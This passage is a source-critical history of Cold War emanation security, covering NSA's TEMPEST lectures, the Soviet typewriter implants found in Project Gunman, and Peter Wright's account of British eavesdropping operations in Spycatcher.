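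Boak also said there were about half a dozen further phenomena, which he left out because the eight were the most important. NSA therefore knew by 1973 of about fourteen ways a machine could leak its data, and the released papers explain six of them. Boak's list, as released, is not a complete catalogue of what is physically possible, since it explains less than half of what American engineers had found by then.

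### What the papers establish about technique

The lecture's most useful evidence about range comes from tests of the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that could also punch tape or cards. In about 1960 the US Intelligence Board, on which the intelligence agencies sat, was considering adopting it as standard equipment for getting text into and out of computers. The Board asked its counterpart for communications security for advice, and a new Special Committee on Compromising Emanations arranged tests. According to Boak, Flexowriters and similar machines were the strongest radiators of any equipment in wide use for classified work. An untreated teletypewriter was ordinarily hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet. In field tests engineers read Flexowriters as far away as 3,200 feet, and typically at more than 1,000 feet, even in heavy electrical noise.

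One test took place at the Naval Security Station in Washington, where NSA's protection staff then worked. A production office there was using a Justowriter, a similar machine, to typeset maintenance manuals. Engineers parked a laboratory van near the building and picked up a jumble of signals from dozens of machines. When they drove to a petrol station about 600 feet away, across the car park, nearly all the signals faded except the Justowriter's, which they could still read. They estimated that this signal would carry to the grounds of American University, three blocks away.

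If the same receiver can only just read a teletypewriter at 200 feet and a Flexowriter at 3,200 feet, it collects equal power from each at those distances. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so the Flexowriter must radiate (3,200/200)² = 256 times as much. Signals usually fall off faster near the ground and among buildings, so the real ratio was probably higher. An interceptor outside an office full of equipment would have had good reason to ignore most of it and listen for the machine with the strongest emissions.

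Boak did not record the receiver, the antenna, the frequency or how much of the text the engineers recovered. "Readable" could mean most of a document or a few legible lines. The testers knew which machine they were looking for and could park where they liked, although the noisy surroundings made their task harder. Still, the 3,200 feet came from a field test, so at least that range was possible against that model at the time. The figure does not directly apply to modern computers, which use different circuits and voltages.

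After the tests, the government followed the committee's recommendation and barred existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. At home it allowed them to handle only Confidential material, the lowest level of classified information, and only where the user controlled a zone of 400 feet. The engineers had typically read the machines' signals at two and a half times that distance, and at best at eight times, so an outsider who inferred the signals' range from the rule would have badly underestimated it. Officials had accepted a risk at home for low-grade material, and they allowed exceptions for shielded rooms and operational need. Most users could not afford the approved repairs. The CIA stopped using the machines, while most signals intelligence sites kept using them under waivers.

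The 200-foot zone of the early 1950s was not a reliable measure of interception range either; officials had chosen it for convenience. A station that could not control that much ground could run at least ten teletypewriters at once, in the hope that their signals would mask one another, or apply for a waiver. Boak noted that interception beyond 200 feet was much harder than at close range with the instruments of the day, but that nobody had evidence it was impractical.

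Engineers unexpectedly found that lining a room with ordinary acoustic tile made it easier to exploit the sound of a machine inside, because the tile absorbed echoes and gave a microphone a cleaner signal. Soundproofing a room to stop people overhearing conversations could therefore have helped anyone who had already hidden a microphone there.

The papers also openly describe remedies that failed. By 1955 engineers had tried a "balanced" system with ten wires instead of five. Presumably each of the five elements of a character had a pair of wires, with one always doing the opposite of the other, so that every character would radiate in the same way. The wires had to be exactly matched, which proved impractical. Other engineers tried replacing the electrical parts with hydraulic ones, but the result was too cumbersome. Boak admitted that his colleagues were better at finding leaks than at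 stopping them, and found the search more exciting. Their bosses complained and asked them to fix a few of the old problems before finding more.

The passage on anomalies describes an attack that does not require anyone to approach the target. Boak explained two versions. In one, stray signals from the cipher machine leak into the radio transmitter, which broadcasts them along with the enciphered text. In the other, the stray signals slightly distort the shape, timing or strength of the enciphered characters. The Bell mixer's letter A shows how the second version would work. The plain text 11000 combines with the key 01101 to give 10101, which is all that the transmitter is meant to send. Suppose that a fault makes the transmitter hold each element a fraction longer whenever the plain element was a 1. Someone who photographed the signal on an oscilloscope would see two slightly long elements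 followed by three normal ones, and could write down 11000 without knowing the key or attacking the cipher.

An eavesdropper of this kind could record the transmission anywhere the radio signal reached and analyse it at home, with the best laboratory equipment and no risk of arrest. NSA took the possibility seriously enough that its own intercept stations collected samples of American cipher transmissions for several years and sent them in for examination. It found no proven case, so the release shows that NSA understood the method and worried about it, but not that the method worked against a machine in service.

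### What the authors left out

Redactions show where text was removed, but not what an author left out. People responsible for protecting against the collection of emanations wrote both papers, and they wanted colleagues to take a neglected problem seriously. They had reason to lead with the antenna in Japan and the devices in Moscow, but no particular reason to discuss how well the United States collected emanations from others.

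The lectures' Secret classification also limited what Boak could put on paper. In his second volume, he told the story of American drones over Vietnam but referred readers who wanted more to an NSA periodical with a somewhat higher classification. Officials would presumably have guarded successful collection from foreign cipher machines at least as closely as the loss of some drones, so the lecture would probably look much the same even if NSA had been reading an embassy's traffic from its emanations in 1966. The first volume only hints at such collection, as when Boak notes a "modest trend" towards the technique in the American effort. The "TEMPEST Update" in the second volume fills at most two of its 62 pages, and neither volume covers anything after July 1981.

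Easter (2021), in *The impact of 'Tempest' on Anglo-American communications security and intelligence, 1943–1970*, used British and Canadian records as well as American ones. He found that emanations became an important new source of communications intelligence for NSA and GCHQ, particularly against developing countries and members of NATO, which is a much stronger conclusion than Boak's hint. The phrase "modest trend" may have been accurate when Boak wrote it, but a reader who had only the lecture would have underestimated the effort.

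Easter also gives a different account of who discovered the problem. In the lecture, the Americans forget it and rediscover it by themselves, and the British and Canadians appear only when they adopt American policy. According to Easter, Britain and the United States both discovered it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. An in-house American history could easily leave out the allies, since it was meant to explain to American staff how their own programme began.

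The two accounts of Moscow are harder to reconcile. After inspectors found the microphones there, senior officials asked NSA for a damage report. NSA answered that the shielded rooms were already in place and that, in its best judgement, the embassy's cipher operations had been immune. Easter concluded that the Soviet Union could exploit emissions from cipher machines in Western embassies in Moscow, and so read diplomatic traffic, despite the protective measures Britain and America had developed. Both statements can be true, because the shielded rooms protected American machines only once they were installed, and other Western embassies had their own equipment and rooms. But NSA had campaigned hard for the shielded rooms, so it was partly judging its own advice.

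Easter's article is not an independent source on every point. For much of the early American story he cites Boak's TEMPEST lecture, so where the two agree, Easter may be repeating Boak. For British and American collection he relies heavily on memoirs, especially *Spycatcher*, by the former MI5 officer Peter Wright. A later writer who cited Easter to support Wright would be citing Wright twice. The documents that are independent of both Boak and Wright include State Department telegrams, correspondence with the British Treasury and an internal history of Canada's signals intelligence agency. They mostly record how governments protected their own communications, and were written by officials who had to find money for secure rooms and decide which machines their embassies could safely use.

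## Recovered devices and the official histories written about them

A listening device recovered from a wall or a machine is the strongest public evidence that a state has spied in a particular way. It shows that somebody designed it, built it and got it into the target, whereas a laboratory test can show only that an attack is possible, and a retired officer can only claim to have carried one out. Engineers can take the device apart and work out what it recorded and how it sent the data away, but they usually can't tell what the listeners learned or how many similar devices are still in place. Recovered devices are also a biased sample, partly because a receiver across the street leaves nothing in the building to find.

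The best-documented case is Project Gunman, in which NSA removed most of the electronic equipment from the American embassy in Moscow in 1984 and found Soviet implants in the typewriters.

### A warning from an ally

In August 1983 NSA learned that an allied government had found a Soviet implant at one of its embassies. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes in detail what followed. Sharon Maneki was a senior historian at NSA, which published the book for the public and issued a second edition in 2018. By her account, the implant was in some kind of equipment other than a typewriter. People with no technical training could install it quickly, conventional searches tended to miss it, and its operators controlled it remotely. The NSA analysts who examined it concluded that its components must have come from a large modern industry, so the Soviets had probably made more than one.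 They also reasoned that if the Soviets would go to such lengths against a U.S. ally, the United States must be a high-priority target.

Maneki does not name the ally. According to Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a technical reconstruction of the typewriter implants, the ally was France, which had found the device in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. The museum's source is a 2015 article on a Russian news website, and NSA's histories do not confirm the account.

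Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at NSA, planned to bring the embassy's equipment back to Maryland so that engineers could search it more thoroughly and without interference from the Soviets. Maneki notes that they had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs. NSA's director, Lieutenant General Lincoln Faurer, was reluctant to tell the State Department, whose security NSA had criticised for years, or the CIA, which he expected to mishandle the plan. The Secretary of Defense sent the proposal to the White House, and President Reagan approved it in February 1984.

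Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall. The embassy had no central inventory, and the equipment often didn't match its diagrams. NSA took apart and X-rayed each replacement so that engineers could compare it with the record later. They coated some components to reveal tampering and put microscopic marks on the staples that held burlap around the crates. The ambassador learned of the project from a handwritten note and told his staff they were getting an upgrade. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets cut the power to the elevator for "preventive maintenance". The team had to carry most of the ten tons of new equipment in, and eleven tons of old equipment and rubbish out, by hand.

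The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics, but NSA could find only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas.

### The find

About 25 people searched the returned equipment, examining the cipher machines before the typewriters because many of them expected to find the bug there. On the evening of Monday 23 July 1984, a technician working alone in a trailer noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits near the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether these were the memory circuits that some newer typewriters had. They were persuaded that it was a bug because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar running the length of the machine. The technician won the $5,000 that Deeley had offered, but he put the find down to luck, since he could easily have missed it after looking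 at X-rays for so many hours.

Six of the 44 typewriters that NSA brought back contained implants. NSA-trained inspectors then found seven more in the embassy and three in the American consulate in Leningrad, for a total of sixteen.

These figures suggest that the Soviets chose their targets. Six of the 44 typewriters from sensitive areas contained implants, or about 14 per cent. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters, seven of the other 206 contained implants, or about 3 per cent, so a typewriter from a sensitive area was roughly four times as likely to contain one. The numbers are small, and 250 is how many typewriters the embassy needed, which may not be how many it owned. The sensitive areas may also have had newer machines. Crypto Museum suggests that the KGB could have looked for typewriters with TEMPEST modifications, in which case it used American precautions against emanations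 to identify the machines worth altering.

### How the implant read the typing

A Selectric prints with a small ball that has characters embossed on its surface. When the typist presses a key, the machine tilts and rotates the ball to bring the right character to the paper. Crypto Museum explains that six levers control this movement. Two set the tilt, which selects one of four rows, and the other four set the rotation, which selects one of eleven positions in the row. This gives 44 characters, and the Shift key turns the ball halfway round to reach the other 44.

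The Soviets replaced these levers with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced an aluminium bar under the keyboard with a hollow one containing six magnetic sensors. Each keystroke moved a particular combination of magnets, which the sensors registered as six on-or-off signals. The electronics reduced the six signals to four, stored up to eight characters, and sent them in a short radio burst at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz. Some versions used the typewriter's own metal linkage as an antenna. A nearby listening post received the bursts, and its operators could switch the implant on and off remotely.

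Reducing six signals to four saved space but lost information. Six on-or-off signals have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, enough for 44 positions. Four have only 16, so several characters must have shared a code. If C and U shared one, a reader who saw that code after a Q would choose U. Maneki reports that NSA's analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text. Crypto Museum guesses that common letters had their own codes and rarer ones shared codes. It bases this partly on NSA's description of the compressed signal as a "four-bit frequency select word", but "frequency" could also mean that the four bits chose one of sixteen radio frequencies.

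The implant also could not detect the space bar, tab, backspace or Shift, because those keys did not tilt or turn the ball in a way the sensors could register. It missed the hyphen because the ball was already in position for that character. In Crypto Museum's example, "(room A-23)" reaches the listener as "8rooma239". Most of a memo would still have been readable, but names and numbers would have been harder to recover because the surrounding words give fewer clues to them.

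Gunman is very strong evidence that the Soviets used implants, but it shows little about their ability to read machines from a distance, because they added magnets to create a signal, detected it a short distance away and transmitted it by radio. According to Maneki, Moscow barred its own staff at the time from using electric typewriters for classified work. Manual typewriters for that work went to Soviet embassies in the diplomatic pouch, and staff kept them in sealed containers when they were not in use to guard against tampering. The ban on electric machines could reflect concern about emanations, implants that draw on the mains supply, or both.

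### Why the inspectors missed it

The Soviets seem to have known how the Americans searched. American teams used spectrum analysers, which display the radio signals in an area, and much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The implant's bursts ended before the older analysers could register them. Its designers placed the signal close to the frequencies of Soviet television stations, where it was hard to distinguish, and built in a filter to defeat a detector that finds hidden circuits by the harmonics they return. The operators could also turn the implants off during an inspection. A newer analyser might have caught the signal, but only if the typewriter and implant were on and the inspector had tuned to the right range.

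In 1978, six years before the find, American inspectors discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019), a review of Eric Haseltine's book about the case, notes that the book begins with this antenna instead of the better-known typewriters. Crypto Museum reports that the antenna was cut to suit 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the bands the implants used, and suggests that the early implants were too weak to reach the listening post without it. If that is right, the inspectors had found part of the system.

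A technician also examined typewriters in 1978. He assumed any bug would draw power from the mains, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor. Maneki says he found nothing because the implants of that time ran on batteries. But by her own chronology, a typewriter with a mains-powered implant had left for Moscow in November 1977. The technician may not have examined that machine, or it may have looked normal, since only some mains-powered implants involved an altered switch. Her explanation is probably true of the other typewriters.

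### What the Soviets learned

The FBI tried to establish when each altered typewriter had reached its post, where it had stood and who had used it. It failed because the State Department routinely destroyed the records every two years and the staff responsible for the typewriters changed about as often. Maneki nevertheless calls the attack a "lucrative source of information for the Soviets". Her judgement is reasonable given where some of the machines were, but it isn't based on a list of documents that the Soviets had read.

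She also states that the exploitation lasted about eight years, the time from the first delivery to the discovery. NSA's analysts worked out when the typewriters were shipped to Moscow, and most had been there for far less than eight years.

| Shipped to Moscow | Typewriters | Power for the implant | Time until the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 1 | Battery | 7 years 9 months |
| April 1977 | 2 | Battery | 7 years 3 months |
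| November 1977 | 1 | Mains | 6 years 8 months |
| February 1982 | 5 | Mains, improved | 2 years 5 months |
| January 1984 | 4 | Mains, improved | 6 months |

The thirteen Moscow machines were in place for an average of about three years and four months. This is an upper limit on how long the Soviets could have read them, because batteries run down and they collected nothing when a typewriter was off or nobody was listening. Nine of the thirteen arrived in 1982 or later, so the operation was probably most productive shortly before NSA discovered it.

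Nobody caught the installers either. NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit an implant in half an hour. The FBI thought Soviet intelligence had probably installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and NSA found no sign that an American had helped.

### CBS and the two NSA histories

CBS News broke the story on 25 March 1985, eight months after the find. The official accounts came much later. NSA's *Learning from the Enemy* has a public edition and a Top Secret version, and the agency released the latter with redactions in January 2011. Crypto Museum dates the Top Secret version to January 2007, but that version cites a 2008 interview, so the author must have finished it in 2008 or later.

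| Point | CBS News, 1985 | NSA, redacted internal version | Maneki, public edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of typewriters | "About a dozen" | 16 | 16 |
| Duration | At least a year, probably longer | About eight years | About eight years |
| The ally's warning | A friendly embassy had suffered a similar attack | Ally's identity deleted, some features of its implant released | Ally unnamed, implant not in a typewriter |
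| Route of the signal | Antennas in the embassy walls, then a listening post | Typewriter parts as antenna, then a listening post | The same |
| Verdict on CBS | | Right about the attack, some details "oversimplified" | Right about the attack |
| State Department damage report, July 1985 | | Listed in the notes | Not mentioned |

CBS was right about the most important facts. Soviet agents had altered embassy typewriters to capture what secretaries typed and send it by radio to a listening post, and a warning from an ally had led to the discovery. CBS slightly underestimated the number of machines and considerably underestimated how long the operation lasted. It relied on unnamed officials, and by then NSA had briefed so many people that the CIA's director, William Casey, gave up trying to find the leak. Some of those officials had probably heard an NSA briefing, so the CBS report is at best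 partly independent of the histories.

The wall antennas are the most doubtful detail. Crypto Museum thinks them highly unlikely, because Americans had inspected the building thoroughly. CBS's sources may have inaccurately described the chimney antenna.

Magazines had mixed success in explaining the implant. A bugging expert told *Discover* that the ball took a different time to reach each letter, so a computer could identify the letters from sound recorded by a microphone in the room. This was a reasonable suggestion for an acoustic attack, but the implant did not work that way. *Time* speculated that the Soviets had given each character a distinguishing electronic or magnetic signature. Maneki cites this as an example of the press failing to understand the device, but the explanation was close to the truth, though vague. By her own account, each character produced its own pattern of movement,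 which magnetic sensors picked up.

Each NSA version is more revealing than the other in places. The public edition gives the month when the replacement equipment left for Moscow and a $35 million appropriation for embassy security in 1986. Reviewers deleted both details from the internal version. The internal version is blunter about the State Department, calling its attitude to embassy security "lax", where the public edition says security was a "lower priority" for diplomats.

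Reviewers removed the technician's name from the internal version but left in a colleague's remark that it was lucky "Mike" had ignored his advice. Crypto Museum identifies him as Michael Arneson. A Michael Arneson appears in the index to *American Cryptology Book IV*, part of Thomas Johnson's classified history of NSA, which the agency approved for release two days after the Gunman history. As with Boak's lectures, a deletion in one release does not reliably show whether NSA is still keeping the fact secret.

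Other gaps matter more. The internal version's notes cite a report of 11 July 1985 by a State Department damage assessment team, but the text that the note supports is missing, and the public edition omits the report. A sentence in the internal version's conclusion starts to explain what Gunman showed about the Soviets and ends with "in exploiting crypto communications". Reviewers cut words from the middle, so the original might have said that the Soviets were very interested in cipher traffic or that they were less interested in it than in plain text. The corresponding sentence in the public edition praises Soviet ingenuity instead.

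Anyone can check NSA's explanation of how the implant detected keystrokes without relying on the official history. NSA has published X-rays and photographs of the device, and its museum at Fort Meade has exhibited the metal bar. Crypto Museum compared the pictures with an ordinary Selectric and found that the six sensors line up with the tips of the six levers, which supports the explanation. This evidence does not help verify the number of typewriters, the dates or the damage.

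### What the Americans had found before

Maneki writes that until the typewriters were found, the United States believed the Soviets had used only hidden microphones or listening devices to eavesdrop on the embassy. The best-known earlier find fits that claim. In August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carving of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in his Moscow residence until the State Department discovered a microphone inside it in 1952. The Soviets could turn the device on when they wanted, and inspectors could not detect it unless it was in use. This fits illumination, in which a planted reflector gives off a signal only when a beam strikes it. The find is strong evidence that the Soviets could capture speech, but it does not show that they could read information from a machine.

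The claim is harder to reconcile with what NSA's protection staff wrote at the time. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. NSA's 1972 article on TEMPEST describes other objects that the press had not reported. Somebody had buried a large metal grid in the cement ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away. Another wire ended in a fine mesh of hair-like wires. In the article, the staff asked what these objects were for and how they related to "mysterious finds and reports" from Eastern Europe that went back to 1953.

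The grid was well placed to act as an antenna picking up signals from the machines below, but it could also have beamed energy into the room or served a purpose unrelated to the machines. The released part of the article reports no test of either object, so the 1964 find is good evidence that the Soviets had hidden more than microphones, but only weak evidence of emanation collection. The microphones might have picked up the cipher machines as well as speech.

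The antenna found near the cipher centre in Japan in 1962 is weaker evidence still, because it vanished before the officer who found it could follow an order to examine it and perhaps bring it back. The public evidence for it is an account that NSA staff wrote years later. Nobody can now measure which frequencies it suited, whereas those of the antenna in the Moscow chimney are on record. NSA may have learned from cases like this, because in 1984 it removed the suspect equipment before the Soviets knew anyone was looking.

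Maneki's sentence leaves out a conclusion that Boak had reached by the time he revised his lectures in the early 1970s. He thought opponents were probably collecting emanations from a very small number of American installations. From NSA's own field tests, he judged that any success they had was fragmentary and costly, and usually carried considerable risk. He added that opponents could get the same information more cheaply, for example by stealing cipher keys or recording messages that Americans sent unenciphered.

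Maneki's account of Gunman also contradicts her claim. NSA had known since August 1983 that the Soviets were putting implants in an ally's equipment, and many NSA searchers expected to find one in a cipher machine. She may have meant that microphones were the only Soviet devices in the embassy whose purpose Americans had established until then, or she may have been describing the views of the State Department's inspectors, and either would be fair. The claim is wrong if it describes the whole government. The older documents are better evidence because the people who had worried about the problem wrote them before anyone knew about the typewriters.

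### What a list of finds leaves out

Boak remarked that inspectors had found things that a dozen earlier inspections had missed, which allows a rough estimate of how good the searches were. If each inspection had an even chance of finding a particular device, the chance of all twelve missing it would be about one in 4,000. If each had a one-in-ten chance, all twelve would miss it about 28 per cent of the time. A few such finds are therefore easier to explain if a typical search had a low chance of success. This calculation assumes that the inspections were independent, which they probably weren't. Teams using the same methods would tend to miss the same devices, so a dozen searches would provide little more reassurance than one.

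A device was more likely to escape detection if its designers knew how the Americans searched, as the Gunman designers apparently did. The recovered devices therefore probably overrepresent older and cruder designs. The Gunman typewriters are an exception, but finding them took a lot of luck. The Americans had a warning from an ally, the president's approval, and eleven tons of equipment to examine in their own laboratories, and a technician happened to notice a coil. The coil was part of a mains-powered version of the implant, and a battery-powered version would not have had one.

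The finds also come mostly from places where Americans had reason to search hard. The embassy building the United States began in Moscow in 1979 was so full of bugs that the US government eventually rejected it, and in 1991 the KGB handed over plans of what it had installed. No comparable public list exists for a foreign embassy that the United States bugged, since the target country would have had to find the devices and choose to announce them.

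Even among American agencies, the public record depends on which one makes the discovery. In the internal Gunman history, an NSA employee claims that the CIA or the State Department would not have publicised the typewriter implants if either had found them. The public edition omits this claim. The employee was praising their own agency, and NSA itself briefed officials and allies in secret before the story leaked to CBS. But the remark makes it plausible that other agencies have found devices and kept them secret.

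Maneki mentions in a single sentence that NSA carried out investigations in American embassies worldwide after Gunman. She does not give the result, but she lists the investigations among the facts that offered some consolation, which suggests that NSA found nothing. The sentence is missing from the redacted internal version. Crypto Museum has seen no evidence that the Soviets put similar implants in typewriters at other embassies, but it thinks they very likely did, because they had invested so much in designing them.

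## Spycatcher and the testimony of defectors

Outsiders who want to know what an intelligence service learned from its operations usually depend on people who worked for it. The best-known witness on emanations is Peter Wright, the first scientist on the permanent staff of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. His 1987 memoir *Spycatcher* describes three emanation operations. ENGULF used the sound of an Egyptian cipher machine, STOCKADE targeted the French embassy's cipher traffic, and RAFTER detected radio receivers.

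### Three operations

Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* dates ENGULF to 1956, the year of the Suez crisis. The target was a Hagelin, a mechanical cipher machine that many governments bought. According to *Book Review*, a blogger's review of the memoir, British intelligence learned the settings of the machine in the Egyptian embassy by listening to the operator set it up at the start of each day.

The value of that sound depends on how the machine works. A well-known Hagelin model, the US Army's M-209, has six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. The operator sets each wheel before starting a message, so there are 26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 possible starting points. If a wheel clicks each time it moves one place, a listener who knows its previous position can count the clicks to work out its new one. Learning the positions of three wheels this way would leave between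 6,783 and 14,950 starting points, depending on which three, which is few enough for codebreakers to test. They would also need to know the arrangement of pins and lugs inside the machine, which determines how each wheel position changes the text. Even if the Egyptian model was different, the sound would probably have saved GCHQ's codebreakers much of the work, but not all of it.

STOCKADE was a joint operation by MI5 and GCHQ. Crypto Museum reports that it exploited emanations from the cables of French cipher machines, and that the British could read traffic to and from the French embassy in London from 1960 to 1963. Britain was then trying to join the European Economic Community, and France could veto its entry. DeYoung's *Washington Post* article *British Spy Agency Criticized* (1987) reports that, in the unpublished manuscript of his memoir, Wright wrote that the British had also learned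 about France's nuclear force by bugging the embassy and had passed the information to the Americans.

A cable meant to carry only cipher can also carry plain text. Suppose, as an invented example, that the line switches between +1 volt and −1 volt as the machine sends the enciphered elements, and that a fault raises the voltage by 0.02 when the plain element is a 1 and lowers it by 0.02 when it is a 0. Without noise, a reading of 0.98 volts means that the machine sent +1 and the plain element was a 0. Random noise may be much larger than 0.02 volts, but an engineer can measure each element many times before the next one starts, and averaging 100 independent measurements cuts the noise to a tenth. The embassy's machine also deciphered incoming messages. If their plain text leaked onto the cable too, the British could have read traffic in both directions.

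The CIA had already read plain text from an American signal line, so the physics behind STOCKADE was known. MI5 still needed access to the cable, which it could arrange in London.

RAFTER exploited a signal that leaked from most radio receivers of the period. The signal came from a circuit called the local oscillator. Receivers mixed it with the incoming station to shift the station to a fixed lower frequency that was easier to amplify. According to the University of Warwick's *Peter Wright and MI5 begin "Operation Rafter"*, MI5 began trying in the spring of 1958 to find KGB agents' radios in Britain by picking up this leaked signal with a sensitive receiver.

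The escaped signal also shows which station the radio is tuned to. If the fixed lower frequency is 455 kilohertz, a common choice, a set tuned to 7,000 kilohertz usually has its oscillator at 7,455. Someone who detects 7,455 can infer that the set is receiving 7,000, or 7,910 if the designer put the oscillator below the station's frequency. MI5 could then check whether Moscow was sending on either frequency. MI5 also had to distinguish the spy's set from the many other oscillators on a London street, and the university's account lists interference from cars, domestic radios and televisions among the problems.

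MI5 could use RAFTER to detect that somebody in a particular house was listening to Moscow, but not to recover the message. Citizendium's *Operation Rafter* notes that most engineers thought of a receiver as a passive device that revealed nothing useful.

### The pension, the ghost-writer and the ban

The CIA's chief historian reviewed *To Catch a Spy*, the journalist Tim Tate's recent book about Wright's memoir, in the agency's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (Robarge, 2025). According to the review, MI5 agreed when it hired Wright to count his fourteen years as a naval scientist towards his pension. When he retired in 1976 it refused, because it supposedly could not transfer the benefit to a service that did not officially exist. Wright received 60 per cent of what MI5 had promised. That figure fits his service record, since his 21 years at MI5 were 60 per cent of the 35 years that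 should have counted.

Wright moved to Tasmania and wrote a memoir that Robarge calls unpublishable. He then supplied material to the journalist Chapman Pincher for *Their Trade Is Treachery* (1981), in return for a share of the proceeds. The book's main claim was that Sir Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5, had been a Soviet agent. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher denied it in Parliament. Wright was furious, and in 1983 he repeated the charge in a television interview with the producer Paul Greengrass, who later ghost-wrote *Spycatcher*.

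Greengrass's advice affects how far readers can trust the book's details. In a 1987 review for The New York Review of Books, the historian Noel Annan reported that Greengrass had suggested a book full of local colour that conveyed what it felt like to work in the security services, and had predicted that it would make a lot of money if they published it in Australia. Annan found that the book read like a thriller. A vivid detail about a cipher clerk in *Spycatcher* may therefore come from Wright's memory or from Greengrass's sense of what a scene needed.

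Wright's memory is a smaller problem than the delay in writing suggests. He finished the book in 1985, 29 years after ENGULF and 22 years after the end of STOCKADE, but DeYoung wrote that Wright had drawn on a detailed diary covering 1955 to 1976. If so, he probably had a written record of the dates and names. Historians would need to see the diary to know which parts of the published account it supports.

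The British government went to court in Australia to stop publication. Justice Philip Powell ruled against the government in March 1987, and an American edition appeared in July. In October 1988 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a ban was pointless because anyone could bring a copy home from New York. By Robarge's figures the affair cost the government £3 million. The book sold more than two million copies.

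The government would have objected to a false memoir too, so the ban did not prove that the book was true, as some readers thought. *The Spycatcher affair*, a history of the case by the British National Archives, explains that little in the book was new and that it stood out because a retired officer had written it. The government held that officers owed a lifelong duty of confidentiality. Annan gave the example of a former MI6 man who had parachuted into wartime Greece as an army officer with a radio. The authorities refused to let him publish a book about it, although the book contained no secrets and the events took place before he joined MI6.

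The government's conduct in court is no better as evidence. Tate wrote that it admitted, for the purposes of the trial, that everything in *Spycatcher* was true. Charles Moore, Thatcher's biographer, described a similar concession and called it a legal technicality. coldspur's *To Catch A Spy*, a hostile review on an intelligence-history blog, disputes that the concession was made because neither writer gave a source for it. Even if the government's lawyers did make it, their purpose was to keep the argument on confidentiality and avoid discussing operations one by one. The trial did not test whether GCHQ had read an Egyptian telegram.

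Few of the MI5 and GCHQ colleagues who could have corrected Wright's account of ENGULF or STOCKADE did so. Their silence is weak evidence that the account is accurate, because the same duty of confidentiality made it illegal for them to correct it.

Earlier books don't provide independent confirmation either. Justice Powell found that much of the information in *Spycatcher* was already public, and Robarge agrees that much of it had appeared in Pincher's *Their Trade Is Treachery* and Nigel West's history of MI5. But Pincher got some of his material from Wright, so a passage that appears in both Pincher's book and *Spycatcher* may have one source, like the two versions of Boak's lecture.

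### Do the doubts about Hollis carry over?

Wright's reputation as a witness suffered mainly because of his hunt for Soviet agents inside British intelligence. From 1964 he chaired FLUENCY, a joint MI5 and MI6 committee that looked for them. According to DeYoung, he claimed to have found as many as 40 "probable" Soviet spies. According to the coldspur review's summary of a report that MI5 gave Thatcher in May 1979, investigators had followed more than a hundred leads, which they had cut to five by 1973 and by 1976 to one, which was still open. They had found no evidence of penetration in the previous twenty years and nothing incriminating against Hollis.

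Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, surveyed the literature on counter-intelligence in the CIA's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). He called the charges against Hollis and his deputy, Graham Mitchell, false, and complained that books making extreme assertions had distracted the services from their real work. Yet he reviewed *Spycatcher*, and wrote in his introduction that he had included only books that were influential and "historically accurate, at least in general". Cram therefore rejected Wright's main accusation without rejecting the whole memoir. He could not cite the classified sources for some of his own statements, so readers have to take part of his judgement on trust as well.

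Commentators often reconcile these views by describing Wright as a good engineer but a bad detective. David Anderson, reviewing Tate's book in *Literary Review*, thought him less skilled at hunting moles than at electronic surveillance. Robarge calls him a gifted technologist who resented established scientists. The journalist Phillip Knightley, who had read the manuscript of *Spycatcher*, told DeYoung that the case against Hollis was circumstantial but that much of the book described events Wright had taken part in.

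Tate's critics have unintentionally strengthened this argument. In SpyCast (2024), a podcast interview, Tate described Wright as MI5's most senior and experienced counter-espionage officer for twenty years. The coldspur review points out that MI5 recruited Wright as a scientific officer, that he became head of research in its counter-espionage branch only in January 1964, and that he never ran counter-espionage. This makes him less authoritative on Soviet moles, but ENGULF, RAFTER and STOCKADE all began before 1964, while his job was still to make such operations work.

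There are three reasons to be more cautious about the engineering than this suggests.

The clearest example is Wright's story about the Great Seal, the carving in which the Soviets had hidden a microphone. Wright said that the Americans had no idea how the device worked and that he solved it in ten weeks. He spent the next eighteen months developing a British version, SATYR. Crypto Museum reports that FBI papers released in 2014 and 2015 contradict his claim about the Americans, who in 1952 already understood the device very well and could copy it. The CIA was also running its own research on it, codenamed EASYCHAIR, at a Dutch radar laboratory. The Americans may well have concealed this from Wright, so he could have been honestly mistaken, but he still overstated his importance on a technical matter he had worked on himself.

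British papers also show that he was not the only person working on such devices. On 9 October 1952 Churchill ordered MI5 and SIS to take all necessary action, and officials started a programme to develop bugs for British use. By then three British scientists had built miniature devices that transmitted speech, each using a different principle from the Moscow bug. By July 1954 the programme had four prototypes ready for field trials.

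Wright's account of the alleged plot against Prime Minister Harold Wilson raises a different problem, because others dispute how he described his own conduct. DeYoung reports that, in the manuscript, Wright described about thirty MI5 officers planning to smear Wilson as a security risk and said he refused to take part. Robarge writes that Wright led the effort, but gives no separate evidence and may be following Tate. If Robarge is right, Wright misdescribed his own role, so even a participant's account of an operation may not be honest.

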